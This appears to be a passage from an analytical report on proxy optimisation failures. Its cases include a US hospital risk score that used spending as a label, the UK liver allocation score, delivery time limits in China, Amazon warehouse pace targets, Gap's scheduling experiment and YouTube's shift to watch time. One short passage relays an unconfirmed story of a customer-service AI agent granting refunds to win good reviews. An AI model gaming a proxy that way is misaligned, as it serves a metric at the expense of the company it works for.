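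The purpose was to find the patients whom a programme would help most. The developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and used total medical spending in the coming year to represent need. Spending was an attractive label because insurance claims record it accurately, while there is no single measure of health. The choice was also normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

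Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outsiders, they had the scores, the data behind them, the label and the patients' later medical records. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

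| Comparison at the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Spending by Black and White patients with the same score differed by only 3 to 4%, so anyone who checked the algorithm against its own label, spending, would have found little disparity. But Black patients at the threshold for automatic identification had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients there. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier research to calculate that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

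They also simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by counting chronic conditions and treated each as equally serious, so the exact figure depends on that choice of measure.

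### Equal illness, unequal spending

The disparity arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Spending on Black patients was on average $1,801 a year lower among people with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower among people with the same specific conditions.

Suppose, to simplify, that each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's costs. A White patient with four conditions then costs $12,000, and an equally ill Black patient costs about $10,200. A model that predicted both sums perfectly would rank the White patient higher. The Black patient would need the equivalent of another 0.6 of a condition to get the same score. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because both the claims data and the label reflect the lower spending.

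Before adjusting for illness, Black patients in the study cost more than White patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they had more chronic conditions. Costs and illness are correlated, which made cost look like a reasonable proxy. Black patients had higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis, and lower costs from specialists and planned hospital care such as surgery.

All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, for example when transport is poor or jobs leave no time for appointments. They also point to patients' distrust of the health system and to doctors' biases. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more recommended preventive care. The audit does not establish how much each cause contributed.

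A more accurate cost model would not have solved the problem, because accurate predictions of unequal spending reproduce the inequality. It may even have made the problem worse. A cost model that the researchers fitted to this hospital's own patients selected a top group that was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial score. However, the two figures do not cover the same patients, because the researchers tested their model on only a third of the data.

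### The label experiment

That cost model was one of three in an experiment on the choice of label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained all three the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total spending. The second predicted *avoidable costs* (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None of them used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, roughly the top 3%.

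| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group's share of all costs fell by about a quarter, from 16.5% to 12.1%, while its share of chronic conditions grew by about 40% and its share of avoidable costs hardly changed. Whichever of these three outcomes a model was trained to predict, it also did reasonably well at finding patients who scored high on the other two. A developer comparing the models by accuracy alone would have had little reason to notice how much the share of Black patients in the top group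 differed between them.

Total cost appears to have been a poor proxy even for saving money, which Obermeyer and colleagues accept was part of the hospital's aim. Care-management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If the programme can prevent some of those emergencies, a hospital interested only in savings would have had reason to prefer the second model, whose top group accounted for 21.5% of avoidable costs, against 18.7% for the first. The second model's top group was also 21.0% Black.

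### Doctors' discretion and the manufacturer's response

The score alone did not determine who entered the programme, so doctors might have compensated for its errors by enrolling patients who were sicker than their scores suggested. Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with several simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How patients enter the programme | Black patients among those enrolled |
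|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar risk scores | 18.3% |
| Sickest patients among those with similar risk scores | 26.9% |
| Sickest patients overall | 29.2% |

The actual figure was less than one percentage point above the figure for random choice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each level of risk, meaning those the third model predicted to have the most chronic conditions, would have raised the actual figure by nearly eight points. Doctors were not solely responsible for the result, because enrolment also depended on matters such as which practice a patient attended. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that human review will correct a bad label. Doctors consider patients one at a time and cannot easily see a pattern across the whole hospital.

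Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The label experiment used the same type of repair, and the section on remedies discusses how far it applies elsewhere.

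The manufacturer's replication is strong evidence that the problem extended beyond one hospital. The evidence about the repair is weaker, because the 84% reduction came from a trial on stored data, and Obermeyer and colleagues described putting improvements into a later version of the product as a goal. Neither result shows how current scores perform, since developers may have changed their labels.

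### How the UK offers livers

The American score used spending as a proxy for health. The United Kingdom's score for allocating donated livers uses survival, which is much closer to what patients and doctors want, but it counts only the first five years.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Before then, each liver went to a transplant centre according to geography, and the centre chose a patient by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Now a computer ranks adults across the country each time a liver becomes available. The scheme covers livers from donors whom doctors declared dead using brain-stem criteria, about half of the total according to the British Liver Trust, a charity. Livers from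 people who died after their hearts stopped still go to individual centres. On 31 March 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant had 781 patients on its liver transplant list.

The British Liver Trust describes three goals that the health service considered. Allocation by *need* gives each liver to the sickest patient, allocation by *utility* to the person who will live longest after the operation, and allocation by *benefit* to the person whose life the transplant will extend most. Sicker patients may gain less from a transplant because they do not live as long afterwards, so a different person can get the liver under each goal.

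NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes how the organisation chose to rank patients by benefit. In 2013 it set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking by benefit the following year. The organisation's public description of the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, likewise lists more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the list as the expected results.

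A methods paper from 2021, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, defines the resulting *Transplant Benefit Score* as

TBS = M2 − M1

M2 is the patient's estimated five-year survival after receiving this particular liver, and M1 is the estimated five-year survival without a transplant. The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and tumour size, and six about the donor. The scheme offers the liver first to the compatible patient with the highest score, though that patient's doctors can decline it. Time already spent waiting does not count, except for a small group of patients with other conditions, called variant syndromes. The scheme sets aside about a tenth of the livers for this group and ranks its members by waiting time.

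Both survival estimates come from statistical models of past patients, and M1 was harder to build. Before the scheme began, the sickest patients usually got livers first, so their records as untreated patients end at the transplant, when their risk of death was high. Ignoring this would have made waiting look safer than it was, so the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who remained on the list. Few people were still waiting after two years, so there was also little evidence about survival without a transplant in years three to five.

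### Younger patients

The five-year limit can reverse a ranking even when every prediction is correct. The following two patients are invented.

| | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without one | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Benefit within five years | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Remaining life with a transplant | 12 years | 35 years |
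| Remaining life without one | 1.3 years | 3 years |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 10.7 years | 32 years |

A score that counts only years lived within the next five would put the older patient first, although the younger one would gain three times as many years. A more accurate five-year model would not change the order, so by the better-optimisation test the time limit is a defect in the objective, at least if the purpose is to gain as many years of life as possible. The scheme also aims to prevent deaths on the waiting list, and there the older patient has the stronger claim, because 1.2 years is less time to wait for another liver.

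Seven patient groups raised the issue in April 2025 in a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They attribute the five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and argue that it underestimates the benefit to younger people. They also quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, which found that the algorithm predicts more benefit from a transplant as patients get older. It even predicts that some older patients whose disease is too mild for the waiting list would benefit more than many younger patients with severe disease. That result is hard to reconcile with any of the three goals, and suggests that the way the models handle age may be a problem as well as the five-year limit.

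The results for the waiting list were more mixed. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, but death rates became similar across age groups and short-term deaths on the list fell. If the purpose is to stop people dying while they wait, at least part of the shift towards older patients was an improvement.

### Patients with liver cancer

Another concern was that patients with liver cancer received few offers. NHS Blood and Transplant noted this when reviewing the scheme. In November 2019 its liver advisory group agreed to set up a team to examine the effect of updating the survival estimates. The team ran 14 simulations of the scheme with different data and assumptions, and for each it recorded deaths and removals from the list, total years of life and how often a cancer patient ranked first.

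The estimates for cancer patients had a weak basis. The original model of survival without a transplant used complete records for only 660 cancer patients, compared with 3,859 patients without cancer. Updating the data increased the number of cancer patients to 1,387, but information beyond two years was still scarce. The team therefore replaced the observed survival curve with one estimated using other registries. The choice of baseline year also made a large difference to the estimates.

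If poor estimates kept cancer patients low in the ranking, the model was inaccurate, and better predictions would help them. Helping a 30-year-old who loses out because of the five-year limit requires changing the objective. In both cases a group of patients gets fewer livers than people expected, so the complaints look alike from outside, and telling them apart requires access to the models.

### The transplant authority's response

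NHS Blood and Transplant updated the survival estimates in October 2022, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* from October 2025. In May 2023 it also removed inpatient status from the score for patients without cancer. The patient groups understood that NHS Blood and Transplant had adjusted the algorithm to help people with liver cancer, and in 2025 they were still asking whether the change had worked.

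The same review compares outcomes before and after the scheme began. Before it, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. These results are reassuring about the scheme as a whole, but they cannot isolate the effect of the score because they include the pandemic, when several centres closed temporarily. They also do not resolve the complaint about younger patients, since an average can stay the same while risk shifts from one group to another.

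NHS Blood and Transplant also formally reviewed the scheme and, according to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), arranged to present draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties, so its members have a direct interest in how the score treats age. Its response to the draft, *NLOS: Our Response to the Review*, describes proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, introduce appeals and move to a score based on need, with quality of life among the factors. Moving to a score based on need would change the scheme's purpose as well as how it measures that purpose.

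Progress has been slow. PSC Support points out that changes agreed earlier had, according to the draft, gone unimplemented for more than five years. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses age as an input. In late 2025, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were still helping to evaluate and implement changes from the review.

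A software problem in the same scheme took eight days to fix. On 11 September 2019, when NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new rules for kidneys and pancreases, an untested change also entered the liver system by mistake. It altered how many patients appeared in the rankings. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change on 19 September, restoring the earlier version, which everyone could agree was correct. No earlier version of the score treats age in a way everyone accepts, so any new version requires fresh evidence and an agreement about who should wait longer.

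Meanwhile, some patients have relied on livers that the score does not allocate, a separate supply that the American doctors lacked. PSC Support says that centres have helped people with long waits by using their freedom to allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. It wants centres to keep that freedom until a revised scheme has proved fair.

### England's exam grades in 2020

A dispute over England's school grades in 2020 had a similar structure, although it involved an ordinary statistical procedure rather than AI. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the government told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national distribution of grades close to that of previous years, and this became the procedure's objective.

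Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For large classes, Ofqual's procedure used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. It calculated how many pupils at a school should get each grade, mainly from the school's recent results and the pupils' earlier attainment, and then assigned those grades in rank order. An exceptional pupil at a school with no recent top grades could therefore be denied one. In very small classes, where past results were a poor guide, the procedure relied on teachers' grades. These tended to be more generous than the calculated ones, and small classes were more common in private schools.

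The procedure met its objective of keeping national results for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, close to those of 2019. But it lowered nearly 40% of teachers' grades. Pupils noticed at once because their schools held both sets of grades, so they could make the kind of comparison that took researchers years in the American case. The government abandoned the procedure four days after the results came out and let pupils keep their teachers' grades unless the calculated grade was higher.

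The replacement defeated the original objective by making grades harder to compare with those of other years. The share of A-level entries graded A or above rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. Pupils wanted grades that reflected their own work, while universities and employers also wanted an A to mean the same from one year to the next. Without exams, no formula could fully provide both.

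### Data, outcomes and trade-offs

Audits depend on access to data. Obermeyer and colleagues note that companies usually keep large-scale algorithms secret, so outsiders can document a disparity but often have to guess its cause. Without the label, the researchers could have shown that Black patients at the threshold were sicker, but not traced the disparity to the use of cost. NHS Blood and Transplant has published its score's inputs and many statistical details, but the patient groups still found the weight of each factor unclear and asked for an independent review of the calculation.

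Researchers also need a second outcome that is better than the label, and every candidate has errors. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see specialists less often, some of their illnesses will be missing from the records, and the American audit will have underestimated the disparity. In the liver scheme, survival does not measure patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient told the charities that constant itching had made it almost impossible to sleep and impossible to keep a job. PSC Support wants the score to include such suffering, but it agrees with the draft review that there are too few validated ways to measure it in this setting.

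Nobody can directly check whether a patient benefits from a particular liver as much as predicted, because the patient either gets it or does not. Researchers can only test the predicted outcomes with and without the transplant on different groups of patients. The American audit had a similar difficulty. It showed that the score overlooked sick patients, but it did not test the assumption that the sickest would gain most from a nurse's help. Testing that would require a trial of the programme.

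Even with complete records, people would still disagree about the aim. A score based on need might save patients who would otherwise die on the waiting list but yield fewer years of life from each donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant used simulations to estimate deaths and years of life under each version of its scheme, but these estimates could not determine how many extra years of life would justify one more death on the list.

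## Field investigations: delivery, warehouses, shifts and stock

Obermeyer and colleagues could audit the hospital's risk score because one organisation held both the scores and the patients' later records. In logistics, the evidence is usually scattered. A delivery platform records when each meal arrived, but the police record a rider's collision, and a warehouse worker's sore back may not be recorded anywhere. The company keeps the timings to itself and has little reason to look for the harm, because it falls mostly on workers and the public. Outsiders therefore rely on journalists who interview riders, legislators who demand documents, labour groups that count strikes, and researchers who spend years talking to workers.

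These investigators can describe in detail how a target affects people's work. They usually can't tell how common the problem is, since people with a grievance are more likely to talk, and they can rarely show what would have happened under a different target. One exception is a randomised experiment that the clothing chain Gap let researchers run in its stores.

### Shrinking time limits in China

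In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation into food delivery, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. It covered the two dominant platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, whose riders carry meals on electric scooters. The platforms' software predicts how long each delivery should take, assigns the orders and suggests routes.

A former manager of a Meituan delivery station told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. A freelance rider who arrived even one minute late lost half the fee. For riders attached to a station, late orders could lower the station's rating and everyone's pay, and the platforms might drop the lowest-ranked tenth of stations in each region.

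Many riders made up the time by breaking traffic rules. One in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order and estimated that this saved him five minutes each time. Another thought that obeying every rule would halve the orders he could deliver in a day. The navigation software sometimes sent riders the wrong way. A blogger who worked briefly for Meituan found that it gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had been in contact with nearly a hundred riders over four years, called the rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm".

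### How breaking the rules can tighten the limit

Caixin Global (2020) describes a vicious cycle in which riders raced to meet their time targets and the system adapted to the new data by shortening those targets. An invented rule shows how such a cycle can work, though the platforms' actual formulas are more complicated.

Suppose the time limit for a trip is last month's average time plus one minute. Half the trips go smoothly and take 30 minutes. The other half are delayed by a slow kitchen or a crowded lift, and take 40 minutes if the rider obeys the traffic rules. Riders break the rules only when they would otherwise be late, and only as much as they need to.

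| Month | Limit | Smooth trip | Delayed trip | Saved by breaking rules on a delayed trip | Average recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 min | 30 min | 40 min | 0 min | 35 min |
| 2 | 36 min | 30 min | 36 min | 4 min | 33 min |
| 3 | 34 min | 30 min | 34 min | 6 min | 32 min |
| 4 | 33 min | 30 min | 33 min | 7 min | 31.5 min |

In the first month everyone arrives on time without breaking any rules. The average is 35 minutes, so the next limit is 36, and riders on delayed trips now have to save four minutes by running red lights. The system records the faster trips but not the red lights. The average falls to 33 minutes and the next limit to 34. The limit keeps falling towards 32 minutes, where riders have to save eight minutes on every delayed trip by breaking rules.

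If the riders had always obeyed the rules, the average would have stayed at 35 minutes and the limit would have stopped falling at 36, though half their orders would have been late. So the formula alone accounts for four of the eight minutes, and the data from illegal riding for the other four.

Every part of this invented system works as specified. A more accurate model of past delivery times would not help, because the platform needs to know how fast people can ride safely, and the records show only how fast they rode. The American risk score that predicted spending instead of illness had a similar defect.

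*Renwu*'s investigation is good evidence that time limits fell and that riders broke rules to meet them, but weaker evidence that the illegal trips caused later cuts. The station manager remembered three notices from Meituan between 2016 and 2019 telling riders to speed up, which suggests that managers chose at least some of the reductions. Better planning can also shorten deliveries without anyone riding faster. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that improved algorithms let four riders do the work of five. Working out how much each cause contributed would require the platforms' own data.

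The accident figures have a similar weakness. Police in Chengdu recorded 196 traffic accidents involving delivery riders in 2018, with 155 casualties. Sun thought shrinking time limits were the main cause of the rise in accidents. But food delivery was growing quickly, and more trips would have led to more accidents even if each trip had been as safe as before. The number of accidents per million deliveries would be more useful.

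Riders also went on strike more often. The labour group China Labor Bulletin counted ten strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019.

### Station managers and heavy rain

Managers, as well as software, made decisions that put riders under pressure. At the former manager's station, Meituan's system stopped giving a rider new orders once he had 12. On stormy days, when orders flooded in, the manager could assign more by hand, and a single rider might carry as many as 26. An Ele.me station supervisor said managers intervened this way to make riders work at the limit of their speed and ability, not to relieve them. After 2018, the Meituan manager could no longer ask the platform to restrict incoming orders.

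In these cases the software's limit protected riders better than the managers' decisions did. People also decided how much to fine riders for lateness and whether they could take leave. During a typhoon in Shanghai in 2019, one station supervisor banned leave for three days and threatened absentees with a double penalty.

### What the platforms and regulators changed

Both platforms responded within about a day of the *Renwu* article. According to Sixth Tone, Ele.me promised not to punish couriers with good records for late deliveries, and Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer. Meituan also said it would extend delivery times in bad weather or stop taking orders. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, which critics said merely passed the responsibility to customers.

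A rider interviewed by Progressive International (2020) said Meituan had previously allowed a seven-minute grace period, which he considered far too short for the job's unexpected delays.

A buffer's effect depends on how the platform sets later limits. In the invented example, adding eight minutes to every future limit would end the cycle. Riders could obey the rules on all their trips, the average would return to 35 minutes and the limit would settle at 44. If the platform added the eight minutes only once, in the fifth month, the limit would rise to 40.5 minutes and then fall back to 33 within three months.

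In July 2021, China's market regulator and six other national bodies told platforms not to assess riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times. Since March 2022, national rules on recommendation algorithms have required platforms that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest.

Complaints continued after the platforms made their promises. In The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*, striking drivers described impossibly short delivery times, and several said that a single late order could cost them pay or get them suspended. These accounts suggest that harsh penalties for lateness remained in some places, but they cannot show whether time limits became longer on average.

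### Pace and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

The dispute over Amazon's American warehouses has produced more internal documents. The main source is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers, but only 285 documents from Amazon. The workers had volunteered their stories, so they may not be typical. Amazon called the report selective and outdated, and said the committee had ignored evidence that did not fit its conclusions.

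Software at many workstations records how many items a worker handles per hour, the seconds between scans and any idle time. Workers told the committee that Amazon expected them to pick up to 450 items an hour from storage, or to seal 600 packages an hour (one every six seconds) on one type of packing machine. In jobs with numerical targets, a program ranks the workers and automatically issues disciplinary warnings to the slowest 5%. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. In October 2020 these warnings went only to people working at less than half the expected rate, but the committee did not know whether that restriction still applied.

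Amazon denies that its expectations are unreasonable. It says it bases them on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season, and so asks only for what the vast majority have shown they can do. But this method could have the same flaw as the Chinese time limits. Some workers told the committee that they skipped safety steps to keep up, for example by lifting heavy items without help. If the expectations depend on recorded speed, those shortcuts help set them. Ranking is also a problem because there is always a slowest 5%, even if everyone works faster than last year.

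The committee and the company also disagree about how dangerous the warehouses are.

| | Senate HELP Committee | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | All warehouses, and all warehouses not run by Amazon | Warehousing employers with more than 1,000 employees |
| Main figures | 31% more recorded injuries than the industry average in 2023; nearly double the rate of other companies' warehouses in each of seven years | Recorded injuries down 28%, and injuries causing lost time down 75%, between 2019 and 2023 |
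| Explanation | Amazon makes people work too fast | Safety has improved while deliveries have become faster |

Both sets of figures could be correct, since a rate can fall and still be higher than other companies' rates, but neither set isolates the effect of work pace. Warehouses differ in what they handle and how, so a comparison between companies reflects much more than speed. Amazon's trend concerns delivery speed, and the company attributes faster delivery to storing products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If that is right, faster delivery did not require faster work, and the trend cannot show whether faster work is dangerous.

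### Three internal studies

Amazon's own researchers studied pace more directly. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the company began Project Soteria in 2020 to find out why injuries had fallen 40% below their 2019 level early in the pandemic. The team analysed 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees and considered 42 possible influences, including two temporary policies. Amazon had stopped disciplining people for working slowly and had given them more time off.

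The team concluded that both policies had reduced injuries. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. The team asked to continue both policies, but the company's leaders refused. They wanted recommendations that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity".

The team then looked for the highest working rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a set level. This made the rate the objective and injuries a constraint. One calculation suggested that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without more injuries, but only if Amazon made changes such as filling every vacancy and increasing unpaid time off by more than 600%. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

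In 2022 Amazon asked a different group, Core AI, to check Soteria's work, and Core AI reported the opposite relationship. Employees who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

Both findings could be misleading because workers may slow down when they are hurt. One man told the committee that he had picked 212 items an hour before he hurt his shoulder and could manage only 55 months later. Workers like him make slow work look dangerous, even if working fast caused the original injury. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and had no data on the rates people were told to reach. Someone already in pain may also slow down, get a warning and only then report an injury, which would make Soteria's warnings look more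 harmful than they were. A member of Core AI later testified that Soteria had not controlled for other differences that might explain its results.

In a pilot at one Washington state warehouse between April and June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Their musculoskeletal disorders, which affect muscles, nerves and tendons, fell by 50%. Picking slowed from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but by the end it was faster than at the start. This suggests that safety and output need not conflict, although one site over three months is a small test. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that it made this programme permanent.

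Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, estimated how many items a person could safely pick in a ten-hour shift. Its upper limit was 1,940, but pickers averaged 2,398, and some sites exceeded 3,000. The team estimated that enforcing the limit would lower the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. That figure is suspicious because cutting picks from 2,398 to 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction. The team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. The team also found that each extra 100 items raised the risk by 0.7 to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce risk by only about 3 to 4%.

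The team proposed software that would enforce the limit by making people take breaks. Amazon approved a trial that was designed to measure disruption to its operations and was too small to measure injuries. Amazon says the trial showed that the breaks were ineffective. But an Amazon witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit, so the trial did not show whether an enforced limit would prevent injuries.

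Amazon also points to a case in Washington state, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state had not proved that the pace of work was hazardous. The decision survived an appeal. It is important support for Amazon's position because the judge heard criticism of Soteria as well as evidence from workers and ergonomists, but it does not establish that the pace was safe.

### Software and managers

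In both delivery and warehouses, calling everything "the algorithm" hides decisions that people made.

| | What the software did | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Food delivery in China | Predicted delivery times, assigned orders and suggested routes | Penalties for lateness, leave during storms, orders above the software's limit |
| Amazon warehouses | Timed scans, ranked workers and issued warnings | The threshold for warnings, whether to pause them, and whether to adopt the researchers' proposals |

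If the committee's account is correct, Amazon's case is partly a proxy optimisation failure and partly a choice between productivity and workers' health. The count of items per hour does not measure workers' health, and a program that enforces the count more strictly may cause more injuries. But by August 2020 the company's leaders had evidence that the warnings might be harmful, and they gave productivity as a reason for not changing the policy.

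The Chinese platforms also wanted low costs and fast deliveries in their own right. Meituan's delivery cost per order fell by 0.12 yuan in the year to the third quarter of 2019. From the company's point of view, the system was achieving part of its purpose, but it failed the riders and anyone they hit.

### Stable schedules at Gap

A narrow target may sometimes harm the company that sets it. Many shops try to match staff hours closely to expected customer numbers, so employees' shifts change from week to week. This looks efficient if a manager compares wages with forecast sales, but that comparison leaves out sales the shop may lose because its staff are late, tired or less committed. UNC Kenan-Flagler, one of the researchers' business school, describes the question as whether unstable scheduling really makes companies more efficient and profitable.

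Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, tested this with Gap in 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago, nine of which served as a comparison. The other 19 gave shifts fixed start and end times, let employees work the same shifts each week, and created a core team of part-time staff. According to the University of Chicago, median sales rose by 7% and labour productivity by 5%.

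A later paper in *Management Science* reports a smaller increase in sales. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8%, which together raised productivity by 5.1%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*. The researchers attribute the improvement to greater effort and less lateness. With these changes, a store that took $100,000 with 1,000 hours of work, or $100 an hour, would take $103,300 with 982 hours, or about $105 an hour.

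Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the delivery and warehouse investigations provide. But the experiment covered only twenty-eight stores, all of which agreed to take part, and the treated stores made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

The treated stores sold more while using less labour, so the old schedules were not even saving hours. The result also does not quite show that minimising labour hours harms a shop, since a proxy failure would require the shop to do well on hours and lose money as a result. The experiment does show that unstable shifts, which made employees' lives harder, were not necessary for efficiency.

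HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reports that stable scheduling brought Gap nearly $3 million in extra revenue over the ten-month study, but that the company had not committed to stable scheduling when the results came out.

### Miscounted stock, excess cans and generous refunds

Some failures in logistics are probably simple errors, even though they look like wrong objectives. In May 2026 Starbucks confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had stopped using an AI tool for counting milk, syrups and other ingredients, about nine months after deploying it. Reports of inaccurate counts preceded the decision. The model was inaccurate, but there is no sign that its objective was wrong, since the shops needed accurate counts and a tool that counted better would have served them better.

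The evidence for two other stories from 2026 is much weaker. In one, an AI system at a drinks maker caused the company to produce many excess cans. In the other, a customer-service agent gave people refunds to win good reviews. People have repeated both stories widely, usually without naming the company or providing records, so they are best treated as unconfirmed.

The story about the cans, if true, may describe a recognition error rather than a bad target. If the system failed to recognise finished cans, it would undercount stock and order more production, and better recognition would fix the problem. Better recognition would make no difference if managers had instead rewarded the system for keeping the production line busy. The system's stock counts in the company's logs could distinguish the two explanations.

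The refund story fits the definition of a proxy optimisation failure more closely. Good reviews are a proxy for good service, and an agent that grants refunds to get them improves its reviews at the company's expense without improving the service. But the story is convincing only if the agent's training or instructions rewarded good reviews. A chatbot that gives in to persistent customers would grant the same refunds and get some good reviews, even if reviews had no influence on its decisions.

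## Companies' own accounts: feeds, video and chatbots

Companies seldom publish what they train their systems to achieve, which is why the refund story is hard to judge. But much is public about YouTube, Facebook and ChatGPT, because YouTube and OpenAI explained their decisions and a former employee leaked Facebook's documents.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, distinguishes four levels of objective inside such companies. Company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users, are at the top. Teams have their own goals, which they typically measure over six to twelve months by comparing users who got their new features with users who did not. Before launching a feature, teams usually run a test of a week or two, with its own measures of success.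 Finally, the ranking formula contains quantities such as the probability that a person will click on a post.

A launch test that uses the same measure as the ranking formula will probably approve any mistake in the formula.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that attracted views. In an account YouTube published in 2021, Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the recommendation system, describes a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan keeps clicking on promising titles and finding people in their bedrooms talking about the match, yet each click counted as a success because it added a view.

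In 2012 YouTube switched from views to watch time as its measure. It applied the new measure to suggested videos first and to search later, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. Views immediately fell by 20%. By the old measure this was a serious failure, so YouTube could keep the change only by deciding that views were the wrong thing to count.

In September 2012 YouTube gave video makers two reasons for the switch. People often abandoned the videos they clicked on, and the company took longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier. YouTube also wanted to grow. People watched over 4 billion hours of its videos a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day.

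YouTube reported that viewing time rose immediately. This is weak evidence that viewers were happier, because engineers had just set the system to increase viewing time. Cunningham and colleagues report that people also returned to the site more in the long run, which is a better sign.

Video makers had begun to adapt before the post appeared. Some shortened their videos so viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire, because it was optimising the length of the whole viewing session.

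### Satisfaction surveys

Critics inside and outside YouTube later said that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, as Fortune (2019) reported. Goodrow gives a milder reason for going beyond watch time. The company did not want people to regret the time they spent, and he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

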